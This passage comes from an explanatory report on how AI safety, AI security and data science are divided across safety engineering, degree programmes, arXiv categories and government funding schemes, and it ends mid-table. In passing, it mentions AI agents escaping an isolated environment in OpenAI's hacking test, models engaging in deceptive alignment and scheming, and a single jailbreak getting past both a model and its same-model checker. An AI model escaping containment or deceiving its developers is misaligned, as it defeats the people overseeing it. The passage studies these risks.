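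McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which emphasizes a model's capabilities, from "downstream" safety, which analyzes a product in its setting. They find the upstream emphasis unsurprising because the models are so general, but they doubt that a capability can be judged without its setting. For example, the Google DeepMind framework they examined set a threshold for models that could acquire resources to run extra copies of themselves. Such a model might do great harm, or it might use the copies to make pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer.

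Safety engineers have already tried to analyse parts without a fixed use. The car industry's main safety standard lets manufacturers assess a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several arrangements. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

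Khlaaf and Myers West would therefore assess each application separately, much as aviation authorities certify each aircraft design and have no general test for "vehicles". This would work for the dosing program, but a hospital that buys a general-purpose model can analyse only its own ward. It can't see how the developer trained the model, and McDermid and colleagues say downstream analysis depends on seeing the design.

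The developers' reply is strongest for dangers that hardly depend on the product, such as a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, and weakest when the developer uses the model itself. OpenAI's hacking test had a definite purpose and setting, and the company had foreseen that an agent might reach the internet, since it tried to isolate the agents, so an ordinary hazard analysis would have been possible.

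### Attempts to join the two traditions

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method to the most advanced models. Analysts using it on OpenAI's hacking test would have examined the command "stop the test", among others, and asked what could happen if nobody gave it, as was the case after the alert on 27 June.

McDermid and colleagues suggest looking for ways a model's safeguards could fail together. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a copy of the same model to check the answers, one cleverly worded request might get past both. They also want engineers to learn from AI safety work, so that those who use a language model to plan the voyages of crewless ships know its weaknesses before they analyse the ship. They know of no theory for upstream safety comparable to the engineers' models of how faults lead to failures.

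*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and have an independent party review it. A safety case would cover one system, whereas the companies' existing safety frameworks are policies for the whole organisation. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that writing safety cases would make developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety instead.

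Safety engineers have sketched what a proper safety case for an AI system might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The main claim in their sketch is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe. It examines the danger that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. For each danger, the developer has to present controls and evidence from development, release and the period after release.

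In the weapons example, the developer has too much training data to remove every dangerous fact, so it uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because some requests will still get through, the developer adds further training and safeguards. Training on people's ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and someone at the company has to accept that risk explicitly.

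Deceptive alignment is harder to fit into the old methods. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported cutting the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. An industrial safety device that achieved the same reduction, a factor of at least ten, might qualify for the lowest of the four integrity levels. The comparison is generous because some models can recognise when they are being tested, which a device such as a valve cannot do.

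Engineers weigh the probability of harm against its severity, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a tiny probability would make the risk unacceptable. To avoid this problem, they suggest the British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable". But this rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and no cost seems excessive when the harm is infinite, so a regulator would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction to tolerate.

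## How do universities and research publications separate the three fields?

Krishnan's list of the marks of a discipline ends with institutional form, which includes taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Data science and cybersecurity have all three. AI safety has doctoral programmes and student reading groups, but no code of its own in the American government's list of degree subjects.

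### Official lists of subjects

The US Department of Education sorts degrees using the six-digit codes of the Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP). The department's Institute of Education Sciences uses the codes to report how many degrees and certificates colleges award in each field. In 11.1003, the code for information security, the first two digits stand for computing and the first four for the narrower group of information technology administration and management.

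Data science got its code later. The American Statistical Association's *Department of Education Adds New Program Classifications for Data Science, Data Analytics* (2019) announced that the US Department of Education had added codes for data science, data analytics and applied statistics that June. The department put data science under heading 30, for programmes that draw on two or more subjects and do not fit inside any one of them. The American list therefore places security under computing, but data science under neither computing nor statistics.

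Artificial intelligence has a code under computing, whose definition covers symbolic inference and the simulation of human learning and reasoning. It does not mention machine learning, which appears in the definitions of data analytics, business analytics and financial analytics. A college that teaches students to build something like the dosing program might therefore find a better match under analytics than under AI.

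The list of degree codes has no entry for AI safety under either computing or interdisciplinary programmes. A university that opened a degree in AI safety could use the code for AI, or one of the codes for "other" computing or interdisciplinary programmes. Official figures would then count its graduates together with those of different degrees. The American Statistical Association uses the codes to track statistics degrees, but a society of AI safety researchers could not use them to track degrees in AI safety.

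The gap is weak evidence against the field, though, because the department revises the list only about every ten years and released the current version four years before the first AI safety institutes opened.

The UK, by contrast, uses a flat list of 1,092 subject terms, described in HESA's *The Higher Education Classification of Subjects (HECoS)*. HESA, the agency that collects British university statistics, introduced the list for the 2019/20 academic year. It generates the code numbers at random, so they don't indicate where a subject belongs. HESA records which subjects are related, such as optometry and orthoptics, but the relation is symmetric, so neither subject is placed under the other. A separate scheme, the Common Aggregation Hierarchy, sorts the subjects into larger groups.

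The British model separates whether a subject exists from what it is part of, while an American code combines the two. Someone using the British model could therefore accept AI safety as a subject and still argue about whether to group it with computing. However, HESA describes subjects as persistent areas or branches of knowledge, and it may be hard to show that AI safety is persistent if Krueger is right that the term's meaning has changed more than once since 2015.

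China's Ministry of Education decides which undergraduate majors exist and updates its catalogue far more often than the Americans update theirs. Zou (2026) reported in *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* that the 2026 edition added 38 majors, bringing the total to 883. The additions include commercial artificial intelligence, brain-computer science and "embodied intelligence", which covers AI that acts in the physical world. Zou names no new major in AI safety, and the engineering part of the 2025 edition had none either.

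The 2025 catalogue placed AI under electronics and placed information security under computing. It listed data science twice, once under statistics and once under computing as "data science and big data technology". It also listed a related major, big data management, under management.

The catalogue also shows which subjects the state wants to control. A K in a major's code means that the ministry allows only selected universities to open it. In 2025, information security and cyberspace security had a K, but AI and data science did not.

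For 2026 the ministry created a category for interdisciplinary majors. According to its notice, as excerpted in *学科简报* (2026), a Chinese university library's newsletter, the category began with 11 existing majors, such as future robotics, and four new ones. A degree combining machine learning with law and safety engineering would fit naturally there, much as the United States classifies data science as interdisciplinary. China could also add such a degree sooner. Zou reports that Chinese universities opened 10,200 undergraduate programmes and closed or suspended 12,200 between 2021 and 2025.

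Universities do not always follow the ministry's groups. Beijing Jiaotong University's *北京交通大学 2026 年本科招生专业（类）目录* (2026), a list of its undergraduate majors, puts AI, data science, software engineering and information security in a single computing group for admissions, although the 2025 catalogue grouped AI with electronics.

A new university in Wuhan is China's first stand-alone university for cybersecurity, according to Global Times' *China's first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026). Its first four majors are AI, data science and big data technology, software engineering, and computer science and technology. None has "security" in its name. The university is meant to supply cybersecurity staff to government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so it seems to treat cybersecurity as its graduates' job, and AI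 and data science as subjects they need for it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, as Qi and colleagues noted in their discussion of nuclear diplomacy. It appears in the names of majors throughout the 2025 catalogue, and English translators choose "safety" or "security" according to the subject.

| Chinese name | The ministry's group | Usual English name |
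|---|---|---|
| 安全工程 | Safety science and engineering | Safety engineering |
| 食品质量与安全 | Food science and engineering | Food quality and safety |
| 辐射防护与核安全 | Nuclear engineering | Radiation protection and nuclear safety |
| 信息安全 | Computing | Information security |
| 网络空间安全 | Computing | Cyberspace security |

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the subject usually shows which is meant. Food *anquan* is mostly about preventing contamination, and network *anquan* is mostly about keeping out intruders. With AI, both meanings make sense. A course called 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) might teach students to stop a model from harming patients, to stop an attacker from poisoning its training data, or both. The translator has to pick "AI safety" or "AI security", so an English reader who sees only the translation may think the course is narrower than it is.

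The same goes for departments. If an English-speaking school of cybersecurity hired people to work on reward hacking, it would seem to be moving into another field's territory, which is one of the occasions for boundary work that Gieryn describes. A Chinese school with *anquan* in its name could hire the same people without seeming to leave its field, because the word means both "safety" and "security".

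Remarks by Chen Jing, a vice president of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, may reflect the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Chen told Global Times that the Wuhan university was an effort to address "AI system security" at the source, and listed algorithmic bias, data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the emerging risks. Poisoning and adversarial attacks are deliberate, but bias often is not, as with the algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Bias looks out of place on an English list of security risks, but all three could be problems of *anquan*. The newspaper quoted Chen in English, so the link to the Chinese word is only a guess.

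Chinese also has a narrower word, *anfang* (安防), for guarding against intruders and other deliberate threats. The catalogue uses it for the major in aviation security management. A university could use it to separate AI security from AI safety, but *anfang* usually suggests guards, cameras and alarms, so it would be an odd word for protecting a model file from theft.

### Model curricula and accreditation

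Professional bodies publish model curricula that describe what graduates in a subject should know, which government codes do little to specify. In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and two other organisations published one for cybersecurity, CSEC2017. Its eight areas range from the security of data and software to that of organisations and society. CSEC2017 defines cybersecurity as a computing-based discipline that keeps operations going "in the context of adversaries", so its definition includes an opponent, as the min-max formula does.

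An ACM task force followed in 2021 with a curriculum for data science. It covers only the computing a data scientist needs and leaves the statistics to statisticians, but it still includes an area for privacy and security.

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, divides computer science into 17 areas. One covers AI, another covers security, and a third covers society, ethics and the profession. AI safety has no area of its own. A lecturer who followed CS2023 could teach distribution shift under AI, prompt injection under security and the bias of a hospital algorithm under ethics without mentioning that some people place all three in a single field.

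ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, has criteria for cybersecurity and data science but not for AI safety. An accredited cybersecurity degree must teach "adversarial thinking" as well as confidentiality, integrity and availability. An accredited data science degree must cover the whole life of a data set, from collection to the presentation of results. Employers can use these criteria to get some idea of what graduates have studied without reading the syllabus, which they can't do when hiring for AI safety jobs.

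Standard curricula also have a drawback, since they can fix what is taught in a subject before its practitioners agree on its methods. The safety engineers at York and the researchers at METR would probably write very different curricula.

### What students actually have to study

The University of York in Britain offers a doctorate in AI safety, the *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Students write an 80,000-word thesis and work in York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, which brings several disciplines together. The programme accepts applicants who have studied computer science, engineering or mathematics, as well as law, philosophy, sociology, economics or health sciences. York runs a programming bootcamp before the first term for those who need it.

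The University of York's UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance says it runs the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. The programme grew out of safety engineering. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, and one of its research leads, John McDermid, co-wrote the comparison of "upstream" and "downstream" safety. Its 35 partners include Jaguar Land Rover, Bradford's teaching hospitals, the Welsh ambulance service and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Staff have named roles for ethics, law and responsible AI but none for cybersecurity or statistics, although a list of roles is weak evidence of what students learn.

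The words "solely" and "multidisciplinary" matter in York's claim because an older British centre also trains doctoral students in safe AI. King's College London leads the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence in collaboration with Imperial College London, and the centre's address is the Department of Informatics at King's. Its students concentrate on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules rather than numbers learned from data. Researchers can check these rules using logic and sometimes prove that a system will always follow them.

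The King's–Imperial centre considers an AI system safe when its makers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, which is close to what safety engineers call reliability. But the patient could still bleed at midnight even if researchers proved that the dosing program always meets its eight o'clock target. York's engineers would start from the bleeding instead. The two approaches complement each other well, though, because once somebody has thought of a 24-hour limit, a proof that the program never breaks it would be better evidence than any number of tests.

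Three master's degrees combine the fields in other ways. Carnegie Mellon University's Information Networking Institute runs an information security version of the university's *M.S. in Artificial Intelligence Engineering*. Students starting in 2026–27 take 105 units of core courses and 18 of electives. The core includes 48 units of AI and 36 of information security, and the rest covers networking, business and professional development.

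The AI part includes a compulsory 12-unit course in trustworthy and ethical AI engineering, which makes up about a tenth of the degree. Students also choose one of three introductions to machine learning, and only one, "Introduction to Machine Learning with Adversaries in Mind", refers to attackers in its title. Every student must take a course on using AI in information security. A graduate could therefore know much more about using AI to catch intruders than about protecting a model from them.

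The University of Aberdeen's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning, MSc* gives equal weight to using AI for security and to securing AI, under the slogan "AI for Security, and Security for AI". It teaches secure software development, digital forensics and ethical hacking alongside machine learning. Aberdeen also wants its students to make AI systems robust, responsible and compliant with regulations. Responsibility and compliance go beyond defence against attack, so this security degree includes part of what others call AI safety. However, the ten example careers that Aberdeen advertises, such as penetration tester and information security architect, are all in cybersecurity or general IT.

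The University of Chicago places AI safety under data science in its first degree devoted entirely to AI. *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI* (2026) announced a nine-month degree for students with a strong technical background, with the first intake in autumn 2027. The university's Data Science Institute will offer it with the Physical Sciences Division. The degree has four core courses and five electives, and a single core course covers "AI security, safety and governance".

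Chicago arguably makes every student learn something about safety, which many computing degrees do not. A single course leaves little time, though, to explain why a checksum fails against a forger, how to build a fault tree and what the law requires. The content will depend largely on who teaches it, since a security engineer and a safety engineer could both follow the course title and have few lectures in common.

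Required courses are a better guide than programme titles to how a university divides the fields, and they show that the host department matters a great deal. York's doctorate grew out of safety engineering and recruits lawyers, while the King's–Imperial centre is run from an informatics department and focuses on proofs. Carnegie Mellon and Aberdeen teach AI to future security specialists. Five programmes that were not chosen at random cannot show which arrangement is most common.

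### Learning AI safety outside a degree

Many people first study AI safety in a reading group. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the summer syllabus of MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants meet in small sections once a week for eight weeks, with no work between meetings, and an experienced student leads the discussion. Those new to machine learning can teach themselves the basics from a separate unit.

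The first meeting covers forecasts of AI progress. The next two distinguish "outer alignment", which is about giving a system the right goal, from "inner alignment", which is about whether a system trained on that goal adopts it. The dosing program's eight o'clock target would come up under outer alignment, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims would come up under inner alignment. Later meetings cover how to supervise and test AI systems, how to examine their inner workings, regulation and liability, and careers in the field.

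One meeting is on "threat models", a term from cybersecurity that has changed its meaning. For a security engineer, a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. MAIA's examples include attackers, under bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, but also AI systems that seek power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of their institutions to AI without anybody attacking them. The term here means something like "a way that AI could lead to disaster", which a safety engineer might call a hazard.

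The syllabus does not mention hazard analysis or safety cases, which are central to York's tradition. One student could finish MAIA's course and another York's doctorate, both having studied AI safety, with little shared reading. MAIA's course has only eight meetings, so it can't be expected to cover as much as a doctorate.

By Krishnan's criteria, the reading group is evidence that AI safety has a vocabulary, some theories and a body of work to teach. It also shows what the field lacks, because a student group can change its syllabus every term (MAIA keeps an archive of its earlier one) but cannot award degrees or appoint professors.

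### Counting publications

Researchers can publish in a field before universities settle what it is. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET used citations to look for AI safety research within the machine learning literature. It merged several large databases of papers, including a Chinese one, and grouped the papers into clusters by their citations to one another. It then mapped the clusters, placing those with the strongest citation links near one another, and searched the map for clusters on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (teaching a model what its goal should be).

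Grouping papers by their citations does not depend on what authors call their work. A paper on side effects can belong to a safety cluster without containing the word "safety". This is especially useful with Chinese papers, because a search for *anquan* ("safety" or "security") would also return research on food safety and firewalls. Reviewers who want to know what each paper says instead search for key terms and read the results, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did in their review of peer-reviewed safety papers.

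People cite colleagues they know, so citation clusters show who reads whom, which is not always who works on the same problem. If safety engineers and machine-learning researchers studied the same fault in a self-driving car but never cited each other, the method could put them in different clusters. Someone must also decide which clusters count as AI safety, and that decision depends on the disputed definition of the field.

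CSET says that "AI safety" has come to refer mainly to technical research on unintended AI behaviour, and calls the term a fuzzy catch-all. It includes work on deliberate attacks, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning, under robustness. These attacks fit its definition because the model behaves in a way its designer did not intend, even though the attacker did. Lin and colleagues instead classify problems by whether anybody meant harm, so they put the same attacks under security.

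Because these definitions differ, a claim about the size or growth of AI safety research means little without a stated definition. Suppose a database contains 1,000 papers, of which 500 are about attacks on models, 200 about accidental failures in unfamiliar conditions, 200 about interpretability and 100 about reward learning. All 1,000 are AI safety papers under CSET's definition, but only 500 are under Lin and colleagues' definition, which places the papers on attacks in AI security. (The numbers are invented, but adversarial examples have been a popular subject.) If the number of papers on attacks then doubled in a year while the rest stayed the same, CSET's count would grow by 50 per cent and the other would not grow at all.

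CSET excludes legal, political and social research, so both counts would leave out much of what York teaches. CSET also acknowledges that its three areas don't cover all the technical work.

Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, and choose a main category for each paper themselves. The archive has categories for AI, machine learning, cryptography and security, and computers and society, but none for AI safety or data science. Its description of the machine-learning category includes robustness and explanation, which roughly match two of CSET's three areas.

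On arXiv, Qi and colleagues filed their paper on safety and security under cryptography and security, while Lin and colleagues filed theirs, on almost the same question, under computers and society. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is under artificial intelligence. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper on resisting attackers is under machine learning in the statistics section, rather than under security.

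A paper's category is weaker evidence than a degree title. Authors can list a paper in several categories, moderators can move it, and some authors pick the category their intended audience is likely to read.

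## How do governments and funders draw the lines?

Authors can choose their own arXiv category, but grant applicants have to fit the funder's definition. Funders publish rules on what they will pay for, and some American rules explicitly separate safety from security.

### One programme for accidents and one for attacks

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and test that claim rigorously. Federal News Network described the aim as applying the safety principles behind bridges and aeroplanes to software.

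NSF ruled out four kinds of proposal:

- applying existing machine-learning methods without considering matters such as rare events and uncertainty
- studying learning systems without also studying their safety
- making a system safer mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks
- securing a system against adversaries

The accuracy rule separates safety from much of data science, and the adversary rule separates it from security. A team that wanted to reduce the dosing program's average error would have been ineligible, as would one that wanted to stop a visitor from forging blood tests. A team looking for doses that meet the eight o'clock target but cause bleeding at midnight could have applied.

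NSF did not explain the rule on adversaries. It already had a large cybersecurity programme, so it may just have wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. The rule is therefore better evidence of how NSF divides its budget than of how it defines safety.

A quarter of the programme's planned money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended a $5 million grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF barred the funder's employees from taking part in any proposal.

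The first awards, totalling $10.9 million, went to 11 projects. According to NSF, they included work on power systems that meet unfamiliar conditions, on robots that learn by trial and error, and on keeping generative AI within its intended behaviour. Most projects concerned vehicles, robots and other machines that act in the physical world, although Open Philanthropy was interested in advanced AI generally.

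One of the 11 has "adversarial" in its title. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic scenarios that might make it fail, and then to improve the software so that it would not fail the same way again. The researchers search for the worst conditions much as an attacker would, but no attacker is involved, and the conditions could arise by accident. The project fits NSF's rules because they exclude research on adversaries but not the mathematics of the worst case.

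Four years earlier, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for early-stage military research, had offered to fund the work that NSF later excluded. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) covered attacks that make a model behave wrongly by manipulating its inputs, including stickers on street signs, tiny changes to digital images and false records added to the training data.

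DARPA excluded ordinary robustness to noise because an attacker may reliably trigger a failure even if noise would cause it only once in a million queries.

GARD also excluded conventional cybersecurity. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek explained that AI systems are software and have all the weaknesses of other software, but that GARD dealt with weaknesses only AI has. His example was a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

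| Research topic | NSF's safety programme | DARPA's GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in a sensor | Yes, if tied to a stated safety goal | No |
| Inputs altered to fool a model | No | Yes |
| Training data poisoned by an attacker | No | Yes |
| Theft of private data from a model | No | No |
| Conventional security of the computers that run it | No | No |

The two agencies used the word "safety" differently, with DARPA in effect applying the test of direction and NSF the test of cause. When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge". NSF's safety programme would have rejected a proposal on that stop sign.

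### How DARPA scored a defence

DARPA measured each defence by how much of a model's lost accuracy it recovered:

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. Suppose a model that reads retina photographs is right 90 per cent of the time normally, 30 per cent under attack, and 75 per cent under attack with the defence. The attack lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points and the defence restores 45 of them, so the score is 45/60, or 0.75. For images, DARPA wanted more than 0.3 in the first phase of the programme, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

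It also compared each new defence with an existing one, such as the method of Mądry and colleagues, by dividing the accuracy the new defence recovered under attack by the accuracy the old one recovered. For example, if an attack cut accuracy to 30 per cent, the old defence raised it to 50 and the new one raised it to 75, the ratio was 45 to 20, or 2.25. The targets for images were ratios of 1.3, 2 and 3.

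A perfect score of 1 means that the attack no longer reduces the model's accuracy. The model may still be unsafe to use, because N may measure success on a poor target, such as the dosing program's eight o'clock test.

### What happened to the two programmes

DARPA planned GARD as a four-year programme. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the armed forces. Other tools are free for anyone to use. DARPA's *GARD* lists a platform for testing defences, a set of software tools, and a collection of images for studying stickers and other physical attacks.

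NSF has archived its safety call, whose last deadline was in January 2024, but some of the research continues. Vamvoudakis describes one award in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. It runs until September 2027 and draws on control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft stable.

Researchers who want NSF money for work on attacks can apply to its cybersecurity programme, whose rules are nearly the opposite of the safety programme's. *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* requires applicants to describe the risk, malicious intent or threat model that they are addressing. It lists attacks on AI systems among its suggested topics, but NSF won't fund projects that are mainly about developing attacks. NSF advises researchers whose work on reliability involves no malicious or deceptive threat to try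 its other programmes, such as the one for computer-controlled physical systems.

NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on this programme, six times the annual budget of the safety programme. This exaggerates the difference in support for AI research, because the money also covers cryptography, networks, privacy and much else, and AI and cybersecurity together make up one of five broad topics. The next date for applications is 25 January 2027, according to the programme's entry on the government's grants website (NSF, 2024, updated 5 October 2026).

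NSF no longer takes education proposals under the cybersecurity programme and now directs those applicants to other schemes, including one that combines AI and cybersecurity education with scholarships for future government employees. For research, NSF asks whether there is an attacker, but it will support teaching that covers both AI and cybersecurity.

### AI Forge puts accidents and attacks together

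In June 2026, DARPA and NSF invited universities to join AI Forge, a joint programme on AI for national security. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), has three parts: interpretability, control (making a system reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). AI Forge therefore covers attacks, which NSF's safety programme excluded, as well as the accidents that programme was meant to address.

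Some of the agenda's 15 research challenges need methods from more than one field. For example, DARPA wants better sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an AI agent, and proposes to design them on the security principle of "zero trust", under which no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the system. The first danger it names for them to contain is that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's intentions, which is an alignment problem. OpenAI's hacking test, in which agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them, shows why a developer might want both alignment and security engineering.

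Another challenge concerns models that keep learning while in use. If the incoming data change, the world may have changed or an attacker may be feeding the model false records, and DARPA wants methods for telling the two apart. In the hospital, a sudden run of low blood test results could come from a new group of patients or from a visitor using a laptop to send false results. A statistician would know how to detect the change, but might not think to check whether the laboratory had sent the results.

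The agenda also borrows from safety engineering. DARPA wants tests that estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures instead of average performance, and that contribute to an assurance case, which is much like a safety case. But none of the 15 challenges has the word "safety" in its title. DARPA prefers "reliable", "secure" and "controllable", so a search for government spending on "AI safety" could miss AI Forge.

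The programme's projects must serve national security, and DARPA wants them to address problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no immediate profit. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, a nonprofit will run the forum where universities, companies and officials choose and manage projects. Eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that helped set the agenda, so the choice of important problems reflects their views as well as the government's.

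Each project could receive between $750,000 and $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), which summarises DARPA's request to universities. NSF's cybersecurity programme pays at most $1.2 million over up to four years. A one-year grant suits a team that already has staff and software. It would be less useful for training doctoral students, which the government-funded centres at York and King's College London do.

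*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared on LessWrong, a website where many alignment researchers discuss their work, so the organisers seem to have wanted applicants from that community too. The first round had closed by late August, when GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* told universities to wait for the next schedule.

### A grant to define AI security

NSF also gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 for a workshop and a paper to describe AI security as a field, under a grant that ran from September 2025 to August 2026. The grant record, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI security an "emerging discipline".

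The National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* is about protecting AI systems and does not cover the use of AI to attack or defend other computers. The Academies covered that subject in a separate report in June 2026. According to Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that report called for better security across society because AI is making both attackers and defenders more capable.

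The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes a workshop held in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026. One session aimed to define AI security and distinguish it from both traditional cybersecurity and AI safety. Another covered how to adapt established security principles to AI, including "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access it needs.

If the organisers are right that AI security differs from both neighbouring fields, there are two boundaries to draw. Mackoul (2026) supports the boundary with cybersecurity in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*. Introducing a CAISI request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, she writes that securing them is in many ways fundamentally different from earlier security problems.

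The workshop is a first step toward a discipline by Krishnan's criteria, because it brought specialists together to agree on a vocabulary and is supposed to produce a research agenda. But calling a discipline "emerging" is partly a prediction, and NSF used the phrase before the workshop had met to define the subject. The Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience hosted the discussion, so people from security had more say in where their field ends.

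In May, D'Amico (2026) reported in *Securing AI Systems* that the paper would set out research priorities and gaps. In August, the Academies still listed it as in progress.

### Britain's institute changes "safety" to "security"

Governments also draw lines when they name their agencies. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

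None of these has to involve an attack on an AI system. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country and its citizens, as in "national security". Most of his examples belong to AI safety in its broad sense and have little to do with what the National Academies mean by AI security.

The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

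Unintended harm stayed in the institute's remit. In a statement to Parliament that month, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. A model that escaped human control would therefore still be the institute's concern, even if nobody intended harm.

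The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech (Fortune, 2025). The institute would therefore be unlikely to study the algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were, although the algorithm affected patients' care. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, treated this change as the main news of the announcement.

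The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work would not change. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the move away from bias.

Hogarth and Kyle could be right about most of the institute's daily work, and Birtwistle could still have reason to worry. When an agency says publicly that it will not focus on a subject, that affects what its staff propose next, even if few of them were working on it before. The name change might not be visible in Chinese, since *anquan* would fit both names.

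### The American institute drops both words

The US institute changed its name less than four months later but, unlike the British institute, did not include "security" in the new name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

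Lutnick defended the change on security grounds and also complained about regulation. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that the change would help the department find vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. He also said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation for too long.

CAISI kept much of the institute's work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) said that it would continue to house CAISI, which would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and for joint research. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems but would still evaluate their safety and vulnerabilities.

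People disagreed about how much the name change mattered. MacKenzie published a statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". But Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and international competition.

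CAISI's later work gives some support to the first view. CAISI helped develop AI Forge, which includes research on systems that pursue the wrong goals, one of the oldest subjects in AI safety. This shows that an agency can study AI safety without having "safety" in its name. But Carvao's argument is mostly about priorities, and a government can keep a research topic while giving less weight to public accountability.

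NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023, lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "valid and reliable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other four of its seven characteristics are fairness, privacy, transparency and the ability to explain a system's results. The framework describes a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, and a secure system as one that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability.

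A system can have one of these qualities without the others, as the dosing program's faults showed. NIST expects the same organisation to consider all seven and to balance them where they conflict. The list is therefore a reason to measure safety and security separately, but not to put them in different departments.

### One proposal under four sets of rules

To see how these rules apply in practice, suppose a university team asks for $900,000 over three years to make a hospital's chatbot harder to jailbreak. The team will describe the likely attackers and train the model to resist known jailbreaks. It will then pay testers to invent new ones and improve the defence each time a tester succeeds.

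Two of the four programmes below have closed, so the table compares their rules, not the team's chances of getting money today.

| Programme | Does the subject fit? | What would the team have to change? |
|---|---|---|
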